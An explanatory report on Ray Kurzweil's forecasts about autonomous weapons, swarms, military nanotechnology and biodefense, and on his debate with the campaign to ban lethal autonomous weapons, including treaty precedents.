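# Ray Kurzweil on future warfare, autonomous weapons and military AI

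## Kurzweil, his forecasting method and his work for the U.S. Army

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has written about machine warfare since 1993 and who advised the U.S. Army on its research in the mid-2000s. He expects weapons to become smaller, more numerous and less dependent on the people who launch them, and he thinks smarter weapons mean fewer deaths. In 2024 he replied to the campaign for a ban on weapons that pick their own targets. Governments are now discussing such a ban at the United Nations.

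His engineering work was mostly in pattern recognition, in which machines learn to identify letters, sounds or images. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he developed the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind (1976), a keyboard that could reproduce the sound of a grand piano (1984) and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition (1987). He is now better known for his books, especially *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, lists his title at Google as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". His writing on war goes back to a magazine column for librarians, *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993). In it, he credited the 1991 Gulf War victory to the engineers of the Pentagon's contractors and expected computing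 to matter more than geography or firepower in future wars.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil started charting technology so that he could time his products to the market. A product that takes three years to develop has to suit the market at the end of those three years, and he had concluded that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the technology works. He developed the charts into a general thesis, the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) states that the capacity of information technologies and their price-performance, meaning how much computing, storage or transmission a dollar buys, grow exponentially, on curves regular enough to extrapolate.

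A measure that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty, but the early growth is easy to miss. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Kurzweil (2005) gave the example of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. In the mid-1980s it had some thousands of users, and the number was doubling every year. He said that nobody notices when 10,000 scientists become 20,000, but ten doublings turn 10,000 users into ten million, and on that basis he forecast a worldwide network for the 1990s.

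Kurzweil argues that the curve stays smooth because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Any single method eventually reaches its limit. In the 1950s engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, so research turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. A new S-shaped curve began where the old one flattened, and the exponential runs across all these S-curves. Kurzweil also thinks that the doubling time shrinks. For computing he puts it at three years in 1900, two in the middle of the century and one by 2005. His claim of a billionfold gain in 25 years depends on this shrinking, since a steady yearly doubling would yield only about a 34-million-fold gain over that period.

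Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the doubling time, and Kurzweil's own figures don't always match the doubling time he states. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he says that the cost of sequencing one base pair of DNA had halved every year, from ten dollars in 1990 to a penny at the time of the interview, around 2005. That thousandfold fall is ten halvings in about fifteen years, or one every eighteen months. The trend is still exponential, but it gives about a hundredfold gain per decade instead of a thousandfold. A forecast that assumed yearly halving would therefore predict a future capability too early, by a third of the actual wait.

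Kurzweil sets two limits on the law. First, it covers only information technologies. When critics asked him why razors, having gone from one blade to two to four, had not reached eight, he replied that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". He holds that a field comes under the law once it turns into an information technology, as he believes medicine has. Second, the law does not predict details. He compares technology to a gas, which behaves predictably as a whole although no one can predict the path of a single particle, and he does not claim to know which project, company or technical standard will win.

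Both limits matter for weapons. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies to a drone's processor and image-recognition software, but not, or at least not obviously, to its fuel, wings and explosive. The method also can't reliably predict the course of a single project, such as a particular Army procurement program. It can suggest when the computing for a self-guiding weapon will be cheap, but not when an army will buy the weapon or let it fire on its own. A good record of predicting chip prices is therefore weak evidence that Kurzweil's forecasts about war will be accurate.

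### Remote control, autonomy and human control

The Predator was an uncrewed American plane that the U.S. armed in the early 2000s. Kurzweil repeatedly cited it as a sign of what future warfare would look like. He told a New York audience that the armed version "was actually not a plan" and that its use spread because it worked so well.

The Air Force flew the Predator as a remotely operated weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon whose attacks a person decides on from a distance. The crew sat at a ground station, watched the video, chose the target and released the missile. The same plane would become an autonomous weapon if engineers gave it software that compared the camera image with a stored description of a tank and fired when the two matched. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The airframe, camera and missile could stay the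 same. A Predator that flies itself home on autopilot is still remotely operated as long as a person decides on each attack.

Human control is the requirement that a person make, or be able to stop, the decision to use force. The Predator's crew clearly met it. Control is harder to judge in systems that fall between the crewed ground station and the fully self-directed plane. The software might propose a target and wait for approval, or it might start a countdown and fire unless someone cancels. A person can formally stop the attack in either case, but an operator with ten seconds and one blurry picture may not really be in control. How much control is enough remains in dispute.

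Diplomats have made more progress on defining lethal autonomous weapons than on controlling them. Their main forum is a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) that meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the definition above. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries backed the definition, which it called a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

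The wording on human control still varies. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". A background paper for the UN talks, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The second phrase seems to let the amount of control vary with the situation and so leave more to the commander.

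Kurzweil expected commanders to delegate more and more decisions to machines. In an interview for *Robot wars* (Ball, 2005), he acknowledged a "hesitancy" to give machines tactical authority but thought it would fade as the machines improved. He said that within twenty years a commander would probably order a swarm (many machines that coordinate by simple local rules) to "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to it. The commander would decide to use force, but the machines would choose the targets. By this report's definitions, such a swarm is an autonomous weapon even though a human gives the initial order, and it is quite unclear whether that order amounts to human control over each attack.

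### The Army Science Advisory Group

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that he was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group (ASAG), which advised the Army on its science research priorities. The group's briefings, deliberations and recommendations were confidential, so the book's section on warfare describes only the general direction of military research. The Army's liaison to the group was John Parmentola, its director for research and laboratory management. He still held that post in February 2009, according to *Innovative Research Advances Army Training, Warfighting* (2009), a Defense Department news story.

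Kurzweil himself is the main source for the group. No public Army document seems to name it, and the dates of his membership are uncertain. His datable statements about it are all from 2005. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2005 Guardian Award* (2005) quotes him describing "a board of five people", and on 30 November 2005 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was on the "Army science advisory board", a looser name that is easily confused with the Army Science Board, a separate body. His curriculum vitae, which dates from about the turn of 2005, lists a hospital and a music conservatory among his professional organizations but not the Army group. He may have joined after he compiled the list, or left the group out.

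Kurzweil told the New York audience that he had "been pushing the Army in this direction", toward smaller, more autonomous, unmanned weapons, but the Army was already going there. *Technologies for 2020 and Beyond* (Killion, 2004), a set of slides by the Army's chief scientist from April 2004, described a future force that was "Smaller, Smarter, Lighter & Faster". The plan was to cut the soldier's load from about 100 pounds to under 40 and replace 70-ton vehicles with ones under 20 tons. Kurzweil's book gives the same figures for the soldier's load and the same criticism of the tank's weight. A questioner in New York reminded him that Congress had already told the Army to make a third of its vehicles unmanned by 2015. Kurzweil's advice might have confirmed the Army's plans, sped them up or had no effect, and outsiders can't tell which because the group's papers are closed.

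Kurzweil's ideas circulated in Army circles, though not always accurately. War Room (2025), the online journal of the Army War College, cites the law of accelerating returns in an article that questions whether the Army still needs tanks. The article attributes to Kurzweil an estimate that technology advanced a millionfold between 2000 and 2007, but doubling every year for those seven years would give a factor of only 128.

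He also had a business connection to the Army. *Simulated patient helps prepare military medical care teams for bio/chem warfare* (2003), published on his news site KurzweilAI, announced that a company he headed expected $1.75 million from an Army research center for software to train medical teams to treat victims of biological and chemical attack. The sum is tiny compared with the defense program he called for a year later, and the software had little to do with what that program would build, but the project shows that he was working on the subject before he lectured the Army about it.

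### The 2004 keynote

That lecture was "Warfighting in the 21st Century", a keynote address at the 24th Army Science Conference in Orlando, Florida. Kurzweil gave it on 29 November 2004, the first day of the biennial conference. Scientists gathered there "to review progress", as Parmentola put it in the U.S. Army's *Army scientists to discuss changes, assess future needs*. Most of the talk was optimistic. Kurzweil foresaw displays that project images onto the retina, unmanned machines that take soldiers out of the most dangerous places, and, after smart bombs, "smart bullets".

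The exception was disease. In *Army Wages War on Modern Menaces*, a report from the conference for Wired News, Noah Shachtman quoted Kurzweil's warning that engineered pathogens were becoming "the real existential threat we face". Kurzweil told the audience that an engineered virus could be more destructive than an atomic weapon and that there was "really no stopping it". After the talk, he told Shachtman that he worried most about an agent that spreads as easily as the common cold and incubates for years before it strikes.

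Kurzweil's warning and his optimism follow from the same law. If reading and writing genes gets exponentially cheaper, it gets cheaper for attackers too. A year later in New York, he pointed out that a person could already send a genome to a mail-order firm that would make it.

His remedy was a national effort costing tens of billions of dollars, loosely modeled on antivirus software. When a new computer virus appears, specialists analyze it within a day or two and send out a defense. Kurzweil wanted a similarly fast response to biological viruses. One tool he had in mind was RNA interference, in which short pieces of RNA bind to and destroy the messenger molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Viruses depend on these instructions, so in principle a laboratory that has read a new virus's genome can quickly design a matching blocker. He said in New York that he had advised the Army, and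 testified to Congress, about a rapid-response system built on this method and on new vaccine technologies.

To show that biology was speeding up, Kurzweil contrasted SARS, which scientists sequenced in 31 days, with HIV, which he said had taken fifteen years. The HIV figure is wrong, since researchers isolated the virus in 1983 and published its full sequence in early 1985. The speedup was still large, but far smaller than he told the Army. Maj. Gen. Lester Martinez-Lopez, who ran the Army's medical research command, agreed with him that the SARS response was a "good model" and told Shachtman that his researchers had tested more than 200,000 drugs and chemicals against the SARS virus in four months.

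The plan would work less well against the scenario Kurzweil himself dreads, a virus that spreads silently for years. Rapid response starts only when someone detects the virus, so even a fast laboratory would be too late to prevent the earlier infections. A drug also needs trials and factories, whereas computer users can install a patch overnight.

The spending Kurzweil called for rose over the following year. In New York he called President Bush's $7 billion program a good start but "too small by a factor of 10", which implies about $70 billion. He also gave his only hint there of what he had heard as an adviser, saying that the Army was acutely aware of the danger but had neither the money nor the national priority to deal with it. The Lifeboat Foundation wrote in its award notice that he advocated $100 billion.

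Others had said similar things before him. *Bioterror science poised to explode in dark future* (2004) summarized for clinicians a November 2003 CIA report that warned of engineered weapons "worse than any disease known to man". *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington think tank CSBA, was more guarded. It accepted that biological agents might be the most dangerous weapons a terrorist could get, but held that some people had overstated how easily a group could cause mass casualties with them. The Army's view now seems closer to Kurzweil's. Its updated biodefense strategy, as reported in Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026), holds that AI is "dramatically lowering the barrier" to making such weapons, and sets a 2035 target for the Army to be able to fight and win in a contaminated environment.

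Kurzweil never wanted to stop the underlying research. He argued in New York that giving up the technology would drive it underground and leave the defenders worse off. But he did accept limits on what scientists publish. When researchers released the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, he and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in an op-ed for its withdrawal, while admitting that it was probably too late. They also asked governments and scientists to guard the sequences of dangerous viruses as carefully as nuclear weapon designs.

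## Kurzweil's account of future war

Kurzweil set out his view of future war most fully in the warfare section of *The Singularity Is Near*. The section's title names five features: remote, robotic, robust, size-reduced and virtual-reality. He expects operators to direct remote weapons from a distance and robotic weapons to do more of the work themselves. "Robust" describes a communications network with no central hub for an enemy to destroy. Weapons will shrink from the size of a tank to that of an insect or smaller, and people far from the fighting will follow it in virtual reality. Kurzweil argues that once weapons no longer carry people, they will become so small and numerous that they have to make their own decisions.

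### From the tank to the swarm

In an interview for Wired magazine that was online by October 2002, Kurzweil explained the steps with the example of a tank. Once the crew leaves, the tank can shrink to the size of a dog and later to that of an insect. The Abrams, the Army's main tank, weighs more than 70 tons, much of it armor to protect its crew of four. In his 1993 column, Kurzweil called the human crew the main limit on military planes, since a pilotless plane can make turns that would kill a pilot. He said in his interview with Ball that a weapon with no one aboard needs no life support and can take much greater risks.

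An insect-sized machine can't carry a tank's gun, so an army would need a great many of them to replace one tank. With weapons that small and numerous, Kurzweil writes in the book, "it won't be desirable or feasible to maintain human control over each device". *The New Mobile Infantry* (Behar 2002), the Wired article for which Kurzweil gave the interview, reported that a typical ground robot then needed three or four handlers. At that rate, a swarm of 10,000 would need at least 30,000 people. Researchers wanted one soldier to be able to direct several robots, which is possible only if the robots do most of the work alone.

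The argument from numbers shows only that people can't steer every machine. A swarm could fly, avoid obstacles and search on its own and still wait for a person to approve each attack. Whether that person could keep up depends much more on how many targets the swarm finds than on how many machines it has. If 10,000 flying sensors find three tanks in an hour, an officer has plenty of time to look at each one.

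In 1993, Kurzweil expected that when advanced weapons met, they would use their offensive and defensive abilities "within seconds or even milliseconds", too fast for human reflexes to matter. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light. A commander who insisted on approving every shot would therefore lose to one who didn't, so each side has a reason to delegate the decision to machines in case the other side does. This is probably Kurzweil's best argument for autonomy, and it applies even to a single weapon. It works best for machines that fight other machines, such as a missile and the system that tries to shoot it down. It is weaker for a machine that watches a house for a suspected fighter, because there are usually minutes or hours in which to decide.

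Remote control also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or take over. Kurzweil stressed secure communications in 1993 and again in 2005. An autonomous weapon could keep operating without the link, but it wouldn't have to keep attacking. Behar described a small scouting robot designed at Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. Its designers wanted it to retrace its path after losing contact until the signal came back.

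Kurzweil thinks swarms can solve the problem of coordinating so many machines. Each machine in a swarm might follow local rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbors, moving toward ground that none of them has searched, and signaling when it finds something. The group can then cover a whole valley although no machine has a plan of it. Kurzweil compares this to insects that build elaborate colonies though no single insect has the skill to do so. He also cites a 2003 announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that it would fit 120 robots with software of this kind.

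A commander who tells such a swarm to "Take that hill" would follow the battle in a purpose-built virtual-reality environment, because nobody could take in the raw data from thousands of machines. The commander would have weaker oversight than the Predator crew, since software would already have selected and simplified what the commander sees.

Kurzweil thought the robots of 2002 were far from ready for this. Behar listed him among the doubters and quoted him as saying that robotic weapons would not show human intelligence until machines passed the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Kurzweil's 1993 column had explained why war is harder for a computer than chess. A chess program can play well by examining enormous numbers of moves and countermoves, but a weapon has to recognize patterns in a confusing scene and invent its own tactics.

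His dates suggest, however, that he expected commanders to delegate tactical decisions to machines that were still less capable than people in some respects. In the 2005 interview, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 25 years but that the "Take that hill" order was only 20 years away. In the book, he expected many more systems to become fully autonomous once machine intelligence had caught up.

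### Future Combat Systems as planned

Kurzweil's main example of the new kind of force was Future Combat Systems (FCS), a 2000s Army program intended to link soldiers, vehicles and robots in one network. He described brigades of about 2,500 soldiers with some 3,300 "platforms", each with its own computing power. All of them would share one picture of the battlefield. Soldiers would see it on displays in front of their eyes and, eventually, receive it through a direct connection to the nervous system. The Army wanted to be able to deploy a brigade in 96 hours and a division in 120.

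*The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)*, a report for Congress (Feickert, 2005), traced these deadlines to General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, who announced them in 1999. Earlier that year the Army had needed more than 30 days to move a task force built around 28 Apache helicopters from Germany to Albania. Lighter vehicles would travel faster but have less armor. The Army hoped to make up for this with information that would let soldiers find the enemy first and avoid enemy fire. The network mattered so much to the program because its failure would leave crews in thinly armored vehicles without the warning that was supposed to protect them.

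Kurzweil wrote that the network would have no central hubs and would route messages around damaged parts. His description fits the U.S. Army's *FCS 18+1+1 White Paper* (2004), which describes a network housed mostly in the vehicles, so it would move with the troops and need no large separate infrastructure. Destroying one vehicle would remove one set of radios. The design still had local weak points, because each field of ground sensors was to send its findings through a gateway and might be unable to report without it.

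FCS was less robotic than Kurzweil's account suggests. Of its 18 planned systems, eight were vehicles with crews. The other ten were four classes of drone, three of ground robot, unattended sensors, a missile launcher and a field of smart munitions. Weiner (2005), in *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield*, put a typical unit at 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots, or about fifteen soldiers per robot. Most of the 3,300 platforms therefore cannot have been robots.

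The planned weapons varied in how much human control they allowed. A commander could arm the field of munitions, switch it off to let friendly troops through, and arm it again, but one of the launcher's missiles was to have an autonomous mode as well as modes in which a laser marks the target.

Feickert reported that the Army hoped to equip a first brigade by 2014 and up to 15 in all. The Congressional Budget Office thought those 15 could cost nearly $90 billion through 2020, and other estimates for the program went as high as $157 billion. The Army regarded FCS as high-risk, but Kurzweil mentioned only that the details were likely to change. He wrote that FCS was "not a one-shot program" and that it reflected a general military move toward small, remote and autonomous systems. If so, his forecast could be right even if the program failed, which makes the forecast harder to test.

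### Smart dust, nanoweapons and cyberwarfare

Kurzweil expected weapons to keep shrinking well below the size of anything in FCS. The Army was working on drones the size of birds and envisioned others the size of bumblebees. Smart dust would follow, made up of networked sensors that an army scatters over an area to watch it. Kurzweil described devices not much bigger than a pinhead, powered by miniature fuel cells, wind, heat and their own movement. A single sensor might detect only a little warmth or vibration, but millions together could track every person and weapon in enemy territory. He thought they would eventually identify individuals by their DNA.

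Kurzweil expected smart dust of this kind to be used for attack as well as surveillance, and told Ball in 2005 that it would be able to carry out offensive missions within a decade. The book's example of such a mission is releasing nanoweapons, hypothetical weapons built at molecular scale. But elsewhere in the book he put the widespread use of nanotechnology two to three decades away. The two dates are hard to reconcile unless the early dust would only guide larger weapons to their targets.

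Kurzweil believed that nanoweapons would make all larger weapons obsolete, and that a country would need its own nanotechnology to defend itself against nanoweapons. If he is right, no major power could safely stay out of the field. But he gave no design for such a weapon, and he based his argument on the general trend toward smaller machines. The military nanotechnology he could point to in 2005 was mostly protective: stronger armor, chemical detectors on a chip, and plastics that seal their own cracks.

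Kurzweil's account of smart weapons starts from the cruise missile, an existing weapon that recognizes mountains, water and buildings along its route and uses them to correct its course. He wanted to give some of the same ability to bullets, which he called "small dumb missiles". But enemy soldiers are much harder to recognize than mountains, because they move, can disguise themselves and may surrender.

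Cyberwarfare comes last in his sequence. FCS already included plans to infiltrate and disrupt enemy communications with hostile software. Kurzweil expected this kind of attack to become the central issue of war in the late 2030s and 2040s, when people would have software running in their bodies and brains, so that an attack on the software would be an attack on the person. Such attacks also threaten the swarms he describes. Bombs can destroy only some of the machines in a network without a hub, but an attacker who finds one flaw in a program they all run may be able to disable or capture them all. Kurzweil called protection against such manipulation "an obvious top priority".

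Kurzweil reported official plans and made his own forecasts in the same few pages, so readers can easily mistake one for the other. The prediction of a "largely robotic" fighting force by 2025 came from Project Alpha, a small team at U.S. Joint Forces Command that looked for promising ideas and promoted them within the Pentagon. According to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, the team was trying to win support for a new office to coordinate military robotics. Its 2025 date was therefore closer to a proposal than a funded plan. Gordon Johnson, who led the study, said the robots would have to perform at least as well as people, keep soldiers out of danger and save money, and he did not expect them to replace humans on the battlefield.

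| Expectation | Date | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| FCS brigades that deploy in 96 hours | 2010s | Army plan |
| Swarms of small robots at sea, on land and in the air | 2020s | Office of Naval Research and other military programs |
| A largely robotic fighting force | 2025 | Project Alpha |
| Smart dust that can attack | About 2015 | Kurzweil |
| A commander who leaves the tactics to a swarm | About 2025 | Kurzweil |
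| Machine intelligence equal to human intelligence | By about 2030 | Kurzweil |
| Cyberwarfare as the central issue of war | Late 2030s and 2040s | Kurzweil |

### The moral case

Kurzweil thinks this kind of war will kill fewer people. His first reason is that weapons are becoming more precise. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a bridge in a town. If each bomb has a 5 percent chance of hitting, it will need about twenty bombs on average, and nineteen will land somewhere else. If each has a 90 percent chance, one is usually enough. In 1993 Kurzweil contrasted the Gulf War, in which he considered Iraqi civilian casualties "remarkably light", with the "buckshot bombing" of Vietnam. He believes people miss the improvement because television shows them every engagement, whereas the public saw the far bloodier battles of the world wars only in grainy newsreels.

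Precision helps only if the weapon has the right target, and Kurzweil says much less about how targets would be chosen. In the 2002 interview, he gave an example of a robot's orders that treats everyone in an area as an enemy. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is telling enemy fighters apart from civilians who stayed behind or walked in later, soldiers too badly wounded to fight, and people trying to surrender. Someone would have to know that the area held only enemies and would stay that way while the robot was there. Otherwise, even a very accurate weapon would kill civilians as well as soldiers.

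People in the Pentagon were aware of the difficulty. Johnson told Weiner that others had asked him what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus instead of a tank parked nearby. He replied that the military would not let a robot make that decision until it was confident the robot could. He described the goal as "supervised autonomy", in which the machine acts on its own under certain controls, like an infantryman with instructions. But his example for AFCEA was a machine that locates a gunman by sound and returns fire within a fraction of a second. Nobody can supervise a shot at that speed, so people can control it only through the rules they program beforehand.

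The second part of Kurzweil's case, removing soldiers from the battlefield, is easier to accept. A pilot at a ground station is in far less danger than one in a cockpit, and a robot that enters a defended building first may save the soldiers behind it. When Ball asked why American technology had not prevented significant casualties, Kurzweil answered that U.S. deaths in recent wars were around a thousand, against on the order of 100,000 in Vietnam. The usual count for Vietnam is about 58,000. These figures cover only one side's troops, so they are weak evidence of whether the wars killed fewer people overall.

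Kurzweil's most hopeful idea is that machines might one day fight in place of people. In the 1993 column, he recalled a story from his childhood about a civilization that had outlawed war and settled its conflicts by chess. Two countries could similarly let their machines fight, preferably somewhere remote such as outer space. The side that lost its machines would be defenseless and have to submit. The comparison with chess is imperfect, because the loser would give in only out of fear of what the winning machines could do to its people. A government could also refuse to give in and keep fighting with human soldiers.

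Kurzweil admitted that nothing guarantees that weapons will fight only weapons, and that some strategists will continue to hold large civilian populations hostage. The chess model also depends on two sides having comparable machines. By 2005 he had come to expect that most conflicts would involve smaller groups looking for weak points in a society's infrastructure, and such groups would have little reason to send robots to fight other robots in space.

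Safer wars might also be more frequent. Robert Finkelstein, the president of a robotics company and a supporter of military robots, asked in Weiner's article whether countries that could invade others without bloodshed would be more tempted to do it. John Blitch, who had run the Pentagon's program for small ground robots, told Behar that machines built for war "might indeed create more war". Kurzweil expects fewer wars between states because he thinks the internet spreads democracy and democracies tend not to fight each other. This doesn't really answer Finkelstein's question, since a democracy with a robot army might still be quicker to attack a country that isn't a democracy. Johnson even saw it as an advantage that the United States could better endure a long conflict if it lost mainly machines.

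The danger Kurzweil takes most seriously in this area is self-replication. A nanoweapon that copied itself would solve the problem of making trillions of tiny machines, but it might not stop. In a later chapter of the book, he estimates how fast this could happen. The living matter on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and a small replicating machine might use a million. Converting all of it would take 10³⁹ machines, or about 130 doublings from a single one. At 100 seconds per doubling, that is roughly three and a half hours. Kurzweil adds that the machines would have to travel, so the destruction would more likely take weeks. In a worse version, they would first spread thinly around the world unnoticed and then finish in about ninety minutes.

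Kurzweil supports a guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, but he makes an exception for defense. He thinks the world will eventually need a kind of immune system of tiny machines, which may have to replicate to keep up with an attack. The exception is large because a government that built replicating weapons could call them defensive, and its rivals would have trouble proving otherwise. Kurzweil expects self-replication to find "extensive military applications", and he concedes that a determined adversary could defeat the technical safeguards.

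In the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that intelligence "is inherently impossible to control" and that nobody can yet guarantee that future AI will share human values. He doesn't apply this to the autonomous weapons in his warfare section, although he expects them to reach human-level intelligence too.

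## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons and Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil expects armies to hand decisions to machines because it will help them win. Other technologists want to prevent this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations now called Stop Killer Robots, began its public work in 2013. It wants new international law to keep the use of force under human control. AI researchers joined the cause in July 2015 with the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They announced the letter at a large AI conference.

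The signers call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They leave out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets. The ban would therefore allow the Predator drone but not a small armed helicopter that searches for and kills people who fit a description.

The letter now has 34,378 signatures, though most of the signers are not AI researchers. Of the first 20,171 signers, only 2,981 worked in AI or robotics. The organizers' list of fourteen notable signers includes the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, who worked for Google, as Kurzweil did. Kurzweil is not on that list, but he may still have signed the letter, and if he didn't, that would not mean he opposed it.

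### The case for a ban

The moral argument is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signers promise not to take part in making, trading or using such weapons. They hold that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". A soldier understands what a death is and can hesitate or refuse an order, unlike a machine that fires when an image matches a stored profile. This objection would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so Kurzweil's case for precision doesn't answer it. A critic could reply that artillery shells also kill people whom nobody has individually considered, and that civilians might prefer the machine if it hit fewer of them.

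The pledge's signers also object that nobody may be culpable for a machine's decision. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a wedding party for a militia convoy. The commander ordered a search of the valley but not this attack, and the programmers wrote the software years earlier for a different war. They all contributed to the deaths, but none of them intended or foresaw what happened. After a Predator strike, an investigator can at least ask the crew what they saw and why they fired. A law could make the commander answerable for whatever the weapon does, which would probably work for compensation. It would be much harder to convict someone of a war crime over a software error they could not have predicted.

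The third argument is that autonomous weapons will be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they don't require costly materials that are hard to get, so the letter's signers expect them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signers think terrorists, dictators and warlords will eventually buy them on the black market and use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The pledge's signers add that such killings would be hard to trace. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns supports the fear that these weapons will spread, since the processor and the recognition software should get cheaper faster than the other parts. He reasoned the same way about engineered viruses in 2004.

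Finally, the signers fear an arms race, which they consider "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with these weapons. Its rivals would have to follow, and their factories would then supply everyone else. According to the pledge, the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage such a race.

The last two arguments also count against a ban. Weapons that need no rare materials are hard to keep from anyone, and governments that can't manage an arms race may not be able to enforce a treaty either. A ban might still limit the number of weapons, because a militia can convert ten hobby drones in a garage but would need an arms industry to supply a hundred thousand.

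The letter does not dispute the argument that machines reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but it raises the worry that they will also make war easier to start. It also argues that AI can protect civilians without becoming a new tool for killing. For example, software could warn a drone crew that the building on their screen is a school and let them decide whether to strike.

### Kurzweil's reply in 2024

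Kurzweil answered the campaign in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an essay in TIME that he adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He asks whether people would want their own side to observe a ban that hostile forces ignore. If an enemy sent "an AI-controlled contingent of advanced war machines", he expects people would want an even more intelligent force to defeat it. He calls this the primary reason that the campaign "has failed to gain major traction".

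He also argues that AI is inherently dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves peaceful and military purposes. A drone that delivers medicine to a hospital cut off by the rains could later carry a bomb there. An AI that can stop a nuclear attack could also be used to launch attacks. He therefore thinks it is very difficult to usefully restrict the development of any fundamental AI capability.

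His third objection is that "human control" is a hazy idea. If people authorize an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they still have to decide how much discretion to give it. Kurzweil expects the problem to get worse in the 2030s, when brain-computer interfaces add a nonbiological part to human thinking. He predicts that this part will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so by the late 2030s most of a commander's thinking would happen outside the brain. He would rather make AI systems safe and "aligned with humanity's wellbeing" than rely on a distinction between humans and AI that he considers unstable.

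In the essay, Kurzweil does not reply to the accountability argument or to the claim that machines should never decide to kill. He does mention precision, writing that for more than a decade drones have been able to send a missile through a particular window on the other side of the earth. But people operate those drones remotely, so his example supports the signers' view that an army can have precise weapons and keep a person in charge of each attack.

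In 2017 Kurzweil attended a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced a set of principles for AI, and he praises the eighteenth: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." He nevertheless expects military powers to race for superintelligent AI, because it could be decisive in war, and he warns that they may neglect safety as a result. He and the signers both fear an arms race, but they disagree about whether a ban would help. His remedies are better institutions, continued moral progress and AI that is "broadly distributed". The last of these is hard to reconcile with the signers' worry that too many people will have autonomous weapons.

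His reply resembles his argument in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) against Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies entirely. Kurzweil answered that this would deprive people of the benefits, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive the work underground. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained relinquishment", such as the guideline against machines that replicate in the natural environment. A ban on autonomous weapons looks like this narrower kind of limit, since it would forbid one use of AI and leave drones, image recognition and research alone. His general argument from 2005 therefore doesn't rule out such a ban, and his case against it depends on the more specific objections he made in 2024.

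### Can a ban hold without every major power?

Kurzweil's question about hostile forces assumes that a ban has already failed to stop one side. But governments must first decide whether to agree to a ban, and their decision depends on what they want. If each of two rivals prefers to have the weapons whatever the other does, a ban will fail unless someone can catch and punish cheating. If each would rather go without as long as the other does too, the ban can last, provided they can reassure each other. Kurzweil seems to have the first case in mind, while the signers are counting on the second, or on a treaty that can create it.

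A treaty can also let countries retaliate if others break it. Many of the states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. A similar reservation would answer Kurzweil's objection directly, but countries would then have to keep autonomous weapons ready, or at least the means to make them quickly. Each would have reason to be suspicious of the others' stocks.

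The letter's signers point to the bans on chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons. Some countries did violate the chemical and biological bans. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program for years afterward. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its air force later carried out further chemical attacks. Both bans survived, and the United States still finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023.

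That restraint was fairly easy, because a modern army can protect its troops with masks and win with other weapons. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. States banned them in 1995, before armies had put them into general use, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. Autonomous weapons could be far more useful to an army. If Kurzweil is right that machines will settle battles in milliseconds, a country that kept to a ban on autonomous weapons might lose the war.

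The 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the letter does not mention, is a more favorable precedent for Kurzweil. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty held up well for more than two decades. Then in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. These democracies had accepted the moral case against mines, and they answered Kurzweil's question the way he expects people to.

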